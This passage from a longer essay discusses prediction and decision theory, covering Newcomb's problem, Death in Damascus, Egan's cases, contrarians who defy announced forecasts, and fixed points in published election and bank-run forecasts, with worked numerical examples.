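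In a large field experiment in Kenya, rules that Björkegren and colleagues built in this way outperformed rules from standard machine learning. This suggests that a Predictor doesn't always have to keep its method secret to stay accurate. But the experiment compared two ways of building a rule, so it does not isolate how much people change their behaviour when they learn the rule. Even applicants who don't know the rule may guess that lenders like regular payments.

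### Evidence from inspections

Studies of inspections are further from Newcomb's problem, since an inspector observes what people have already done rather than forecasting a choice, but they can still show whether people act differently when someone might be checking. Varas and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie (2003) as evidence that random inspections improved restaurant hygiene, and explain that a restaurant could clean up for an announced visit and pay less attention at other times. This supports the view that unpredictable checks change behaviour, but it does not establish that they change it more than announced checks, which would require comparing restaurants under both systems.

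Lawmakers have sometimes assumed that surprise inspections change behaviour more than announced ones. In the United States, workplace safety rules generally forbid inspectors to announce a visit, except when the workplace must prepare specially for it. This makes sense if many employers are like Ana and could afford to be safe all year. If most were like Beth, unannounced visits that came too rarely would not make them any more careful.

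Evidence from schools is a reason not to rely too much on the simple version of Lazear's argument, in which slow learners are the ones who gain from knowing what a test requires. Varas and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman and others that found some evidence that the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills harmed pupils, especially low-achieving and minority pupils. But these findings concern the testing programme as a whole, so they don't show whether a less predictable test would have served those pupils better.

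### A direct test

No published experiment, on Newcomb's problem or any other choice, seems to have randomly assigned people to a secret or an announced scan, forecast the same decision in both groups and compared their behaviour. In such an experiment, participants could have the chance, on each of 20 days, to do a dull task that people who mean to take one box are asked to do. A program would forecast each person's final choice from what she did on one of those days and fill her box accordingly. One group would know which day, another would know only that it was one of the 20, and a third would do the same tasks without being told of any forecast. The experimenters could vary the length of the task so that some participants resembled Ana and others Beth. If people respond to incentives as the models assume, those who don't know which day counts should do the task on more days than those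 who do when the task is short, and on fewer days when it is long.

The experimenters would need a separate comparison for the final choice, because participants who had worked for 20 days might take one box just to be consistent. They would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between, say, 43 and 53 percent one-boxing.

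## What happens when the subject wants the prediction to be wrong?

A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem hopes the Predictor was right about her, because then her box contains a million dollars. Other subjects lose whenever the prediction is right. A fugitive wants the police to search the wrong town, and a penalty taker wants the goalkeeper to dive the wrong way. If such a subject believes someone has predicted her choice, leaning towards one option gives her a reason to prefer the other.

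### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard example, which Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death was surprised in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from a book compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book names the city he is in.

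Suppose that survival is worth 1 to a traveller, the trip to Aleppo costs her 0.1, and Death is right nine times in ten, both about people who stay and about people who go. Let a be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. On the causal calculation:

- staying is worth a, because she survives if Death is in Aleppo
- going is worth (1 − a) − 0.1 = 0.9 − a.

Her credence a depends on what she expects to do. If she thinks she will go to Aleppo with probability x, then

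a = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

| Chance she gives to going | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Whether she is sure that she will stay or sure that she will go, the other option looks far better. She is indifferent only when her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, which corresponds to a 0.4375 chance that she goes there. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes still looks better to a causal decision theorist as she becomes surer that she will take them, even though she also becomes surer that the opaque one is empty.

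The instability arises only if Death's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + c/2, where c is the fare. Here that threshold is 0.55. If he were right only 54 percent of the time, a would never fall below 0.46, and she would always prefer to stay. The threshold is the same as the one for evidential one-boxing, with the fare in place of k and the value of survival in place of M.

It also requires her to know about the prediction. The formula that connects a with x applies to someone who thinks Death has forecast her choice. A traveller who has heard only that one of the two cities is dangerous, but not which, keeps a at 0.5 whatever she expects to do. Staying is worth 0.5 to her and going is worth 0.4, so she stays and has no reason to reconsider.

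While the informed traveller wavers, only her beliefs change. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a chooser who must take one of two boxes. Both contain $100 if a reliable predictor expected her to take the left one, and $10 otherwise. Her estimate of the money rises as she leans towards the left box and falls as she leans towards the right, which can make her feel that she controls the amount. Gallow calls this feeling an illusion, and a causal decision theorist would say the same if the traveller felt that she controlled the entry in Death's book.

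### Choosing only what one would still endorse

The traveller could ignore her own leanings. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a simple causal reasoner who initially gave herself a 0.01 percent chance of suddenly travelling to Aleppo. When Death speaks to her, she concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees. But she is still relying on her earlier estimate, which her decision to flee should overturn.

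Some causal decision theorists rule this out by accepting only ratifiable acts, which are acts that still look best to someone who is sure she will perform them. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but in the Damascus case neither staying nor going is, so the rule leaves the traveller with no permissible choice.

The rule can also single out an act that looks terrible. In a case from Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*, the god Dionysos has predicted whether someone will choose Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he waits in that city with a mild unpleasantness worth −1, the other of those two cities is safe, and Homs means torture, worth −10. If he predicted Homs, he will gas the other two cities, which makes them worth −25 and Homs −20. Only Homs is ratifiable, because someone who is sure of going there expects the gas in the other cities. Schwarz is unsure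 whether to accept this result. In a comment on the post, Gallow suggests choosing the act that would give the best news about how much good it does. Someone who goes to Homs learns that she is 5 units better off than she would be elsewhere, while someone who goes to Aleppo or Damascus learns that she is 9 units better off than she would be in Homs, so Gallow would choose Aleppo or Damascus.

### Deliberating until neither city looks better

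Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process. The traveller becomes a little more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better, recalculates, and repeats this until neither city looks better. In the example she ends up at 0.4375. Frank Arntzenius thinks a rational person must be in this state when she decides. Joyce thinks she should deliberate until she reaches this state and then pick, as with the poisoned vials, because she should use all the information freely available to her, including information about her own leanings.

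Armendt thinks that causal decision theory needs no such requirement. On his view, the theory recommends whatever is best by her beliefs at each moment, so if she runs out of time at x = 0.25 she should go to Aleppo. He points out that deliberation can take time and effort, and that an equilibrium can be very hard to calculate when there are many options. But he thinks that a person who sees where her deliberation is heading can take a shortcut and just pick.

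The trouble with picking is that Death may foresee the pick. At equilibrium, each city seems worth 0.45 to her. But if Death is right nine times in ten about where she ends up, however she decides, she survives one time in ten and pays the fare 43.75 percent of the time. That averages about 0.056, less than the 0.1 she would average by always staying. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, raise this objection with a Death who never errs, a life worth $1,000 and a fare of $1. A causal decision theorist then flees to Aleppo with probability 0.4995, and if she does, she pays the $1 and still dies.

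Schwarz thinks the problem goes deeper, because indecision is no more stable than a decision. He treats indecision as a state of mind that causes an act by something like chance. If Death can foresee which act will result, an undecided traveller knows that she will die, but thinks that deciding on either city would give her an even chance of surviving. Schwarz considers saying that every option is forbidden, that decision theory has no answer, or that she needs a further rule, but does not settle on any of them. Gallow replies that an equilibrium always exists if indecision does not count as an option. That restores the 0.4375, but the traveller who reaches it still expects to die.

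### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) gives the traveller a third option. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she accepts, but not how the coin lands. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's calculation, which works as follows with the figures used here. If the fee is f, the coin is worth

½a + ½(0.9 − a) − f = 0.45 − f.

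This is the average of the values of staying and going, minus the fee. Either staying or going is always worth at least 0.45, so a causal decision theorist would never pay for the coin. But people who toss it survive half the time, compared with one time in ten for people who choose for themselves. An evidential decision theorist compares 0.45 − f with the 0.1 she expects from staying, so she would pay up to 0.35.

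Lu defends causal decision theory by asking how Death can foresee so much about the traveller but nothing about the coin, and argues that the case for tossing the coin looks weaker once this is explained. In *Dicing with death*, a blog post on Ahmed's paper, Schwarz replaces the fee for using the coin with the loss of both arms. Someone who is sure she will toss the coin knows that Death could only guess where it would send her. Going straight to Aleppo instead then seems to give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. An evidential decision theorist can answer that Death has probably foreseen the choice of anyone who acts on this reasoning.

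Schwarz also distinguishes four versions of the case. With survival worth 1 and no fare, the average results for someone who stays undecided and for someone who follows evidential decision theory are:

| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 0.5 | 0.5 − f |
| The coin only | 0.5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends only | 0 | 0.5 − f |
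| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the version in the third row. Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision there, because indecision isn't stable. He thinks no choice is stable in that version, but that buying the coin may be the best of them.

The timing of the merchant's offer also matters. Suppose he comes the evening before, when the traveller expects to pick a city in the morning and cannot yet settle on one. She can foresee that Death will probably be where she goes, so leaving the choice until morning is worth about 0.056 to her. The coin is worth 0.45 − f, so even a causal decision theorist should pay up to about 0.39 for it. This fits Joyce's advice about paying to avoid such a pick later. Under causal decision theory, she should refuse the coin only if she could choose a city directly when the merchant offers it.

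### Egan's cases

Andy Egan built similar cases without a Predictor and offered them as counterexamples to causal decision theory. *Egan and Agents* quotes the best known, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. He starts out thinking he probably isn't one, so on his current beliefs the causal calculation favours pressing. Egan thinks pressing is irrational, and *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed.

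If a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to Paul and his own death −9, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, where p is the probability he assigns to being a psychopath. As he leans towards pressing, p rises, and once it passes 10 percent he prefers not to press. If almost everyone who presses is a psychopath and no one else is, he settles at about a 10 percent chance of pressing. This chance falls as death gets worse for him, but it never reaches zero.

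In Egan's Murder Lesion, a woman considers shooting an enemy, but a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and certain or nearly certain to miss. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Joyce's figures. One person in five has the lesion, and eight in ten of them shoot, always missing. One in ten people without the lesion shoots, always hitting. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. If the woman thinks she has a 20 percent chance of having the lesion, shooting has an expected value of 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −17.

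Armendt replies that Egan applies advice based on the agent's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. When she expects to shoot, she should think she probably has the lesion, and under causal decision theory she should then not shoot. Armendt adds that people who find shooting irrational have stopped after one step of deliberation. If she takes another step, she expects not to shoot, concludes she probably has no lesion, and finds shooting attractive again.

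This answers the charge that the theory recommends what she expects to turn out worse. But its advice still depends on when she stops deliberating, and at equilibrium she may either shoot or not. She is indifferent when her credence in the lesion is 25 percent, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of shooting. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the chance of shooting as 25 percent regardless of how strong the correlation is, but that is correct only if shooting and the lesion almost always go together.) Unlike the traveller, she has a completely safe alternative. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that in such cases a rational person chooses the safe option. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that a causal decision theorist who dislikes risk can also choose it.

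Ahmed (2010), a critic of causal decision theory, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against it. If Newcomb's problem does not refute the theory, he says, neither do they. That seems right about average results, since causal decision theorists already accept that two-boxers end up poorer. But Egan's cases do add instability, which Newcomb's problem lacks.

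### The reply from functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein treat the traveller's problem as they treat Newcomb's. When she supposes that her decision procedure outputs "Aleppo", she must also suppose that Death is probably there. With the figures above, staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth 0, so she stays, saves the fare and does not waver. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice. As *Death in Damascus* puts it, an evidential agent considers herself doomed in either city and chooses the more comfortable one. On both theories, she should also buy Ahmed's coin if the fee is low enough.

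Soares and Levinstein offer another case against causal decision theory, in which Death is a perfect predictor and the traveller can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she may talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
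| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, Aleppo and Damascus each pay more than Olympus, by as little as $1. Causal decision theory therefore rules out Olympus, and its followers die in one of the cities with nothing. Functional and evidential decision theorists choose Olympus and get $500. A causal decision theorist can give her usual reply, that Death offered those who chose Olympus better options. But the case shows that her trouble with Death doesn't come only from wavering, since she can reject Olympus without hesitation.

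The functional theory gives different answers in Egan's two cases. Soares and Levinstein treat psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways, so whether Paul is a psychopath depends on what his decision procedure outputs, and he should not press. The lesion is a physical condition that does not depend on what the shooter's procedure outputs. In the version they work out, the lesion sometimes overrides a person's reasoning, and her reasoning should recommend shooting whenever it is in control. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. Anyone who rejected causal decision theory because Egan's shooter seemed irrational can therefore raise the same objection to the functional theory.

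The reply also works only if the forecast depends on the traveller's decision procedure. Soares and Levinstein agree that someone should take both of Newcomb's boxes if the Predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. By the same reasoning, if Death bases his forecast on a gene that the traveller has never been tested for, the forecast does not depend on her procedure. Her leaning is still evidence of where he is, so she goes back to wavering. Soares and Levinstein also concede that nobody has a full theory of how similar two procedures must be.

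### Trying to be unpredictable

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match, and loses a dollar if they differ. The player who wants a mismatch is in the same position as the traveller, except that there is no fare. If she shows heads 60 percent of the time and her opponent knows it, he can always show heads and gain 20 cents a round on average. To prevent this, she must show heads and tails equally often and in no predictable pattern. If she shows heads half the time but switches after 60 percent of rounds, an opponent who notices can gain the same 20 cents a round.

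A traveller who expects Death to know her odds but not the outcome should likewise use a fair coin, which gives her an average of 0.45, even though Aleppo costs more. If she went to Aleppo with her equilibrium probability of 0.4375, Death would do best to wait in Damascus every time, and she would average only 0.39.

People find it hard to act randomly without a coin. *Book review*, Poole's review of William Poundstone's *How to Predict the Unpredictable*, reports that people who try to be unpredictable depart from true randomness in recognisable ways. A machine that looks for patterns should therefore be able to beat them. The size of its advantage matters, but the review gives no figure for it. If a machine correctly guessed 55 percent of someone's moves in matching pennies, she would lose 10 cents a round on average. If a traveller picked a city at random in her head and Death guessed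 it 60 percent of the time, she would still survive 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if she chose by reasoning.

Surprising a Predictor helps only someone who gains when it is wrong. The one-boxers in Naito and Shirado's study who tried to outguess the AI had nothing to gain from a wrong prediction.

### What secrecy adds

In Gibbard and Harper's case, Death made his forecast weeks earlier, and the traveller never learns on which day. Neither the timing nor her ignorance of it matters if he forecasts her act. As long as he is equally accurate, her leaning is evidence of where he is whether he wrote his book yesterday or last month, so the instability remains. Binding herself to a choice before the scan would help her in Newcomb's problem, but here it would only make her easier to find. The coin works whether she buys it before or after the scan.

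If Death reads only her state, the time does matter. Suppose that at noon he detects without error which city she intends to be in, and assumes that she will be there. If she knows the scan was at noon and remembers intending to go to Aleppo then, she can safely stay in Damascus. If she knows only that the scan took place at a random moment in the past 24 hours, and she intended to go to Aleppo for 18 of them, she has a 75 percent chance of surviving if she stays. Secrecy has therefore reduced her chance of survival by a quarter. In both cases she can infer nothing more about Death from her present leaning, so she doesn't waver. Participants in the brain-signal experiment could also act differently from the state that had been detected, but they had only a fraction of a second to do so.

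If the traveller doesn't suspect the scan, her choice is no longer unstable, because she has no belief that connects it with Death's. Her decision is easier, but if she stays in Damascus for ordinary reasons, an equally accurate Death still finds her there nine times in ten. She gets 0.1 on average, slightly more than the 0.056 of an informed traveller who wavers and picks, but much less than the 0.45 − f of one who buys the coin. Knowing about the prediction helps her only if she can use it to become less predictable.

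Death's warning can change the outcome. According to *Death in Damascus*, a follower of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies, would ask how Death decides whom to warn. Suppose someone in Damascus flees to Aleppo whenever Death speaks to her. She cannot hear a true warning if her appointment is in Damascus, because the warning would send her to Aleppo and save her. If her appointment is in Aleppo, the warning sends her to it. The man in the story fled because Death had spoken to him. If he had heard nothing and stayed home in Damascus, Death would have been waiting in Aleppo.

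## Can a prediction stay true once its subject has heard it?

In Gibbard and Harper's story, Death tells the man he is coming for him but doesn't say in which city. If Death had named the city, the man could have gone to the other one and made the forecast false. When a subject hears a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what she does next. A Predictor that announces its forecast therefore has to find one that will still be right after she reacts to it, and sometimes there isn't one.

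### Announcing a choice to a contrarian

Suppose a Predictor has to tell a woman whether she will turn her head left or right, and she is determined to do the opposite of what she hears. If it announces "left", she turns right, and if it announces "right", she turns left. Those are the only two options, so its announcement will be false however much it knows about her. But it can still predict her correctly in private by announcing "left" and sealing a note with "right" written on it in an envelope. The note will be correct as long as she doesn't read it before she turns her head.

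Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the Predictor wrong is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose she values an evening at the theatre at $50, one at the cinema at $35, and surprising the Predictor at $20. If she hears that she will go to the theatre, the cinema becomes worth $55, so she goes there. If surprise is worth only $10, the cinema comes to $45 and she goes to the theatre as predicted. A prediction can therefore stay true after its subject hears it, even if she would get some pleasure from proving it wrong.

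In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson reject the common suggestion that the Predictor should work out what she will do and then announce the reverse. They say she acts against whichever forecast it finally gives, however many times it reverses itself.

Scriven also argues that even a Predictor with complete knowledge could not find a forecast that its subject would be unable to defy. In his experiment, somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, and he has done the opposite every time.

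A contrarian choosing between left and right can't prove both Predictors wrong if one announces "left" and the other announces "right". Scriven notes that when each Predictor announces a different option, the number she can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options.

Acting on a forecast may reveal it, even if the forecaster says nothing. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurer rejects a driver's application for collision cover because of his record. The driver can infer that the insurer expects him to have another serious accident, and he may drive more carefully. The Predictor in Newcomb's problem avoids this by acting on its forecast inside an opaque box. If both boxes were transparent, a contrarian could take both when she saw the million and leave the $1,000 when she didn't. The Predictor would be wrong about her either way, although she would get nothing in the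 second case.

### Working out a forecast that nobody announces

Scriven thought that a contrarian could defeat even a secret forecast. If she knows everything the Predictor knows about her and can do the same calculations, she can work out any forecast that the information implies and make it false. Scriven concluded that the information cannot imply a correct forecast. He accepted that a prediction kept secret is still a prediction, but denied that one that cannot be made is a prediction at all.

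Lewis and Richardson noticed that this argument tacitly assumes the Predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations, even though each has to allow for what the other does. Suppose predicting the contrarian takes one hour more computing than she does, and copying the Predictor's calculation takes her one hour more than the Predictor spent on it. If she has 10 hours of computing, a Predictor with 11 can finish, and she runs out of time before she can copy its result. If she has 12, she could copy an 11-hour calculation, but predicting her now takes 13 hours, so the Predictor can only guess. If the Predictor has P hours and the contrarian has A, both can finish only if P ≥ A + 1 and A ≥ P + 1, which no pair of numbers satisfies.

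So a powerful enough Predictor could forecast any given contrarian, and a powerful enough contrarian could escape any given Predictor. Scriven needed a contrarian whom no possible Predictor could forecast. Lewis and Richardson also consider giving the contrarian unlimited time, but then the Predictor could have it too, and neither would ever finish.

Their objection works against Scriven's claim about sealed forecasts, but it doesn't protect an announced one from being defeated. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that however much information, time and computing power the Predictor has, it can still fail if it has to reveal its forecast before the subject acts. A contrarian needs only to hear an announced forecast to defeat it, whereas she has to outcompute the Predictor to defeat a sealed one by calculation.

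### Does the contrarian refute determinism?

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Even if determinism is true, a Predictor with complete knowledge cannot always give its subject a correct forecast. Ismael imagines a box that flashes a green light when fed the forecast "red" and a red light when fed "green". Such a box would be easy to build and would obey deterministic laws, yet any forecast fed to it would be wrong.

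This kind of paradox doesn't seem to show that determinism contradicts itself, although Takács concludes that it does. If the Predictor's program makes it announce "red" whenever it can't find a correct forecast, it will announce "red" and the box will flash green, as the laws require. An onlooker who keeps quiet can foresee both events. The Predictor can foresee them too, but if it feeds "green" to the box, that forecast will be wrong.

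Scriven himself gave up only the idea that determinism implies predictability. He thought a contrarian's actions could still be explained exactly afterwards, quantum effects apart. Her unpredictability is also poor evidence of free will, since the box is just as hard to predict when it receives the prediction.

Ismael adds a reason from physics not to expect perfect Predictors inside a deterministic universe. Past events fix a future one only if nothing else interferes, and a Predictor can collect facts forever without learning that it has them all. According to relativity, some of the relevant facts can't have reached it yet. Light that is now up to 18 million kilometres away can arrive within the next minute and affect what happens, but nobody here can know about it yet. This may not matter much in practice for a small box in a closed room. There, a Predictor can know the wiring perfectly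 and still fail, because it lacks one input to the box, its own forecast.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, asked in the 1960s what the subject of a prediction ought to believe about it. Suppose a scientist reads her brain and secretly predicts that she will choose tea. The prediction is about a brain that hasn't heard it. If she heard it and believed it, her brain would be in a different state, and the prediction might no longer hold. The scientist could perhaps allow for this and find a forecast that would be right if she believed it. But that forecast might be wrong if she didn't, and then she would be right to reject it. MacKay inferred that she isn't unconditionally bound to believe any forecast of her choice until she has made it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that her choice is undetermined, because the scientist's secret prediction can be true all along.

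### A book that its subject can read

Goldman (1968), in *Actions, predictions, and books of life*, imagined a man who reads a complete and accurate account of his own life while he is still living it. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reproduces, the man picks an entry to falsify, then turns to an earlier part of the book and gets lost in memories. When he looks at the clock, it is 3:21. He believes that the entry was for 3:19 and that he has already refuted it. He checks the book and reads "He is reading this sentence", which turns out to be the entry for 3:21.

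Nothing forced him to read the sentence. The book was right because its author had allowed for his reading it, his daydream and his poor memory for times. Goldman used the story to argue that such a book could exist in a deterministic world.

Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a textbook chapter, describes a reader who is harder to write for. Fred Schmidlap looks up which socks he will wear and puts on the other pair. If the author allows for this and changes the entry from green to pink, Fred wears green, so no book he reads beforehand can be correct about his socks. The author could still write a correct book and keep it from him. The two stories are compatible because an author can write a true book for a reader who cooperates, forgets or gets distracted, but not for one who reliably reads each entry in time and does the opposite.

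### Hearing about the future from an oracle

Most people who hear a forecast of their own choice are not contrarians, and they may wonder whether to take it into account. Gallow discusses this question using the example of an oracle that sees the future, as a time traveller might. A Predictor infers what a person will do from what it knows about her, whereas the future events an oracle describes cause what it tells her.

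Suppose someone can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. As she leans towards the $100, she gains evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered what it said, so she shouldn't treat the prediction as fixed while she deliberates. If she takes the $1, she chooses badly even though the oracle was right.

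Reuben Stern takes a different view of a similar case, in which smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs and an oracle tells someone that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow replies that she knows her lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever she does. If smoking is the only likely cause, her decision not to smoke would be evidence against the prophecy. Under Stern's rule, she asks what would happen if she didn't smoke and her lungs blackened anyway. The rule gives no clear answer in the money case, where the chooser would have to imagine taking only the $1 while also taking only the $100.

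A prophecy about an outcome can also make the best choice depend on what the subject expects to do. In another of Gallow's cases, a pauper faces a battle that he has a 90 percent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 percent chance without it. The armour would cost him his savings, and he values his life ten times as much as his savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. If he expects to buy the armour, he can reason that it will probably save his life, but if he expects to go without, he can reason that he will survive anyway and that buying it would waste his money.

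Let c be the man's probability that he will buy the armour. Gallow values the man's savings at 10 and his life at 100. On the causal calculation, buying is then worth 90 + 10c and not buying is worth 110 − 90c, so buying is better only if c is above 0.2. If the man is sure which choice he will make, that choice comes out better, and the prophecy fits both. Gallow accepts these values but thinks the man should buy the armour whatever he expects to do.

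### Publishing a forecast of a share

Many public forecasts give a number for a whole group, such as the share of voters who will support a candidate. People may change their votes when they hear the forecast, but a forecaster can try to allow for this in advance. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's 1954 paper on election forecasts showed when this can succeed.

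Let p be the share that the forecaster publishes and f(p) the share that results once people have reacted. The published forecast is correct if f(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, there is always at least one:

1. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1.
2. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0, and zero or negative at p = 1.
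3. A continuous quantity can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero, so f(p) = p somewhere between.

Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several shares at once, as in an election with three parties.

Suppose that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote share by 0.6 of a point. If the forecaster publishes 65 percent, some supporters decide that the candidate doesn't need them, and she gets only 41 percent. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives the fixed point, p = 0.5, so if the forecaster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 50 percent.

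A forecaster who doesn't know the formula might publish each result as the next forecast:

| Published forecast | Resulting share |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.41 | 0.554 |
| 0.554 | 0.468 |
| 0.468 | 0.519 |

The results get closer to 0.50 because each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, in the opposite direction. This assumes that people respond only to the latest forecast and that their reaction is mild. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.2 points and 0.50 were still the fixed point, a forecast of 0.55 would produce 0.44, and publishing 0.44 would produce 0.572. The errors would grow, even though a first forecast of 0.50 would have been correct.

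To find the fixed point directly, the forecaster has to know how people will react. Scriven points out that the method works only because voters don't have this information themselves. A rich contrarian could pay for her own poll, work out the forecaster's calculation and vote to upset it. Her one vote would be enough to make a forecast of the exact count wrong, though it would hardly change the percentage.

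### When the response jumps

Scriven also found a case in which no published forecast of a candidate's vote share can be correct. Suppose she will get 52 percent if the forecast is 50 percent or less, but only 47 percent if it is higher, because some of her supporters desert her once it shows her winning. Any forecast of 50 percent or less will then be too low, and any forecast above 50 percent will be too high. Scriven thinks such a sudden change is quite likely in real elections, because 50 percent is where the predicted winner changes.

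A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If the candidate's support falls from 58 percent to 53 when people expect her to win, the forecaster can correctly publish 53. In the first example, the forecaster could publish a range, "between 45 and 55 percent", which would be true whether or not the supporters deserted.

The contrarian who turns her head is an extreme case of a jump, since her response switches completely between two values. Scriven argues that she can also falsify a forecast that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the Predictor expects her to choose left r percent of the time, she can choose it (100 − r) percent of the time. But this rule is continuous and has a fixed point at r = 50, where the Predictor is right. To falsify every forecast, she needs an exception that introduces a jump, such as always choosing left when she hears "50 percent".

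Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, asked whether a public prediction about a market economy under uncertainty can be statistically correct if people believe it. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no such prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

The more recent *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches a more optimistic result, that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy is outcome indistinguishability, which a forecaster meets if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from ones drawn at random according to the forecasts. This is compatible with Scriven's example because a forecaster can be right on average and wrong every time. Suppose in many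 elections like his, the forecaster publishes 50 percent two thirds of the time and 51 percent otherwise. The candidates get 52 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second. The average forecast and the average result are both 50.33 percent, although no single forecast is correct.

### A run on a bank

If people tend to do what they hear others will do, there may be several correct forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.

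Suppose a bank can repay 30 percent of its depositors at short notice, and all have equal deposits. Five percent need their money this week whatever happens. The others will withdraw only if they expect more than 30 percent of depositors to do so. If a newspaper that everyone believes forecasts that 5 percent will withdraw, 5 percent do, and if it forecasts that everyone will, everyone does. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning they come true when people believe them, so the newspaper's choice between them determines whether the bank survives. A forecast of 40 percent would be wrong, because everyone would then withdraw, but it would still ruin the bank.

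The response also jumps here, but upwards, from 5 percent to 100. A response that never falls as the forecast rises always has a fixed point, even if it jumps.

The newspaper's record can't show whether it foresaw the run or caused it, because that depends on what depositors would have done without the forecast. Merton noted that the false prophet will point to the outcome as proof that he was right. In Naito and Shirado's repeated game, the fixed prediction that people would two-box also came to look more accurate as people changed their choices.

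Ismael describes an even freer forecaster. Someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is correct. In the notation for shares, f(p) = p for every p, so the oracle needs no knowledge to be right.

### Bandwagons and underdogs

Polls can increase a candidate's support by leading people to expect her to win (a bandwagon effect) or to lose (an underdog effect). Neither effect requires voters to want to prove the pollster wrong. Scriven mentions voters who want a candidate to know he has some support but don't want him elected, and others who switch to their second choice when their favourite has no chance.

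With a continuous underdog effect, exactly one forecast is correct, because the result falls as the forecast rises. An example is a result of 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. A bandwagon effect can allow several correct forecasts, but only if it is strong enough that, somewhere, an extra point in the forecast adds more than a point to the result. A weak bandwagon effect pulls the result towards the forecast without making the forecast true. If the result is 0.4 + 0.2p, for example, publishing 55 percent raises a candidate only from 50 percent to 51.

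Whether an underdog effect can rule out a correct forecast depends on its size and how close the race is. A candidate who would get 52 percent if nobody expected her to win may lose supporters when a forecast shows her winning. If she loses one point, the forecaster can correctly publish 51. If she loses two or more, no correct forecast exists, as Scriven's condition implies. A candidate heading for 58 percent would have to lose at least eight points to rule out a correct forecast.

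Comparing polls with election results can't show how much forecasts influence voters, since a popular candidate would do well in both. To measure that influence, researchers would have to show randomly chosen voters different forecasts of the same race.

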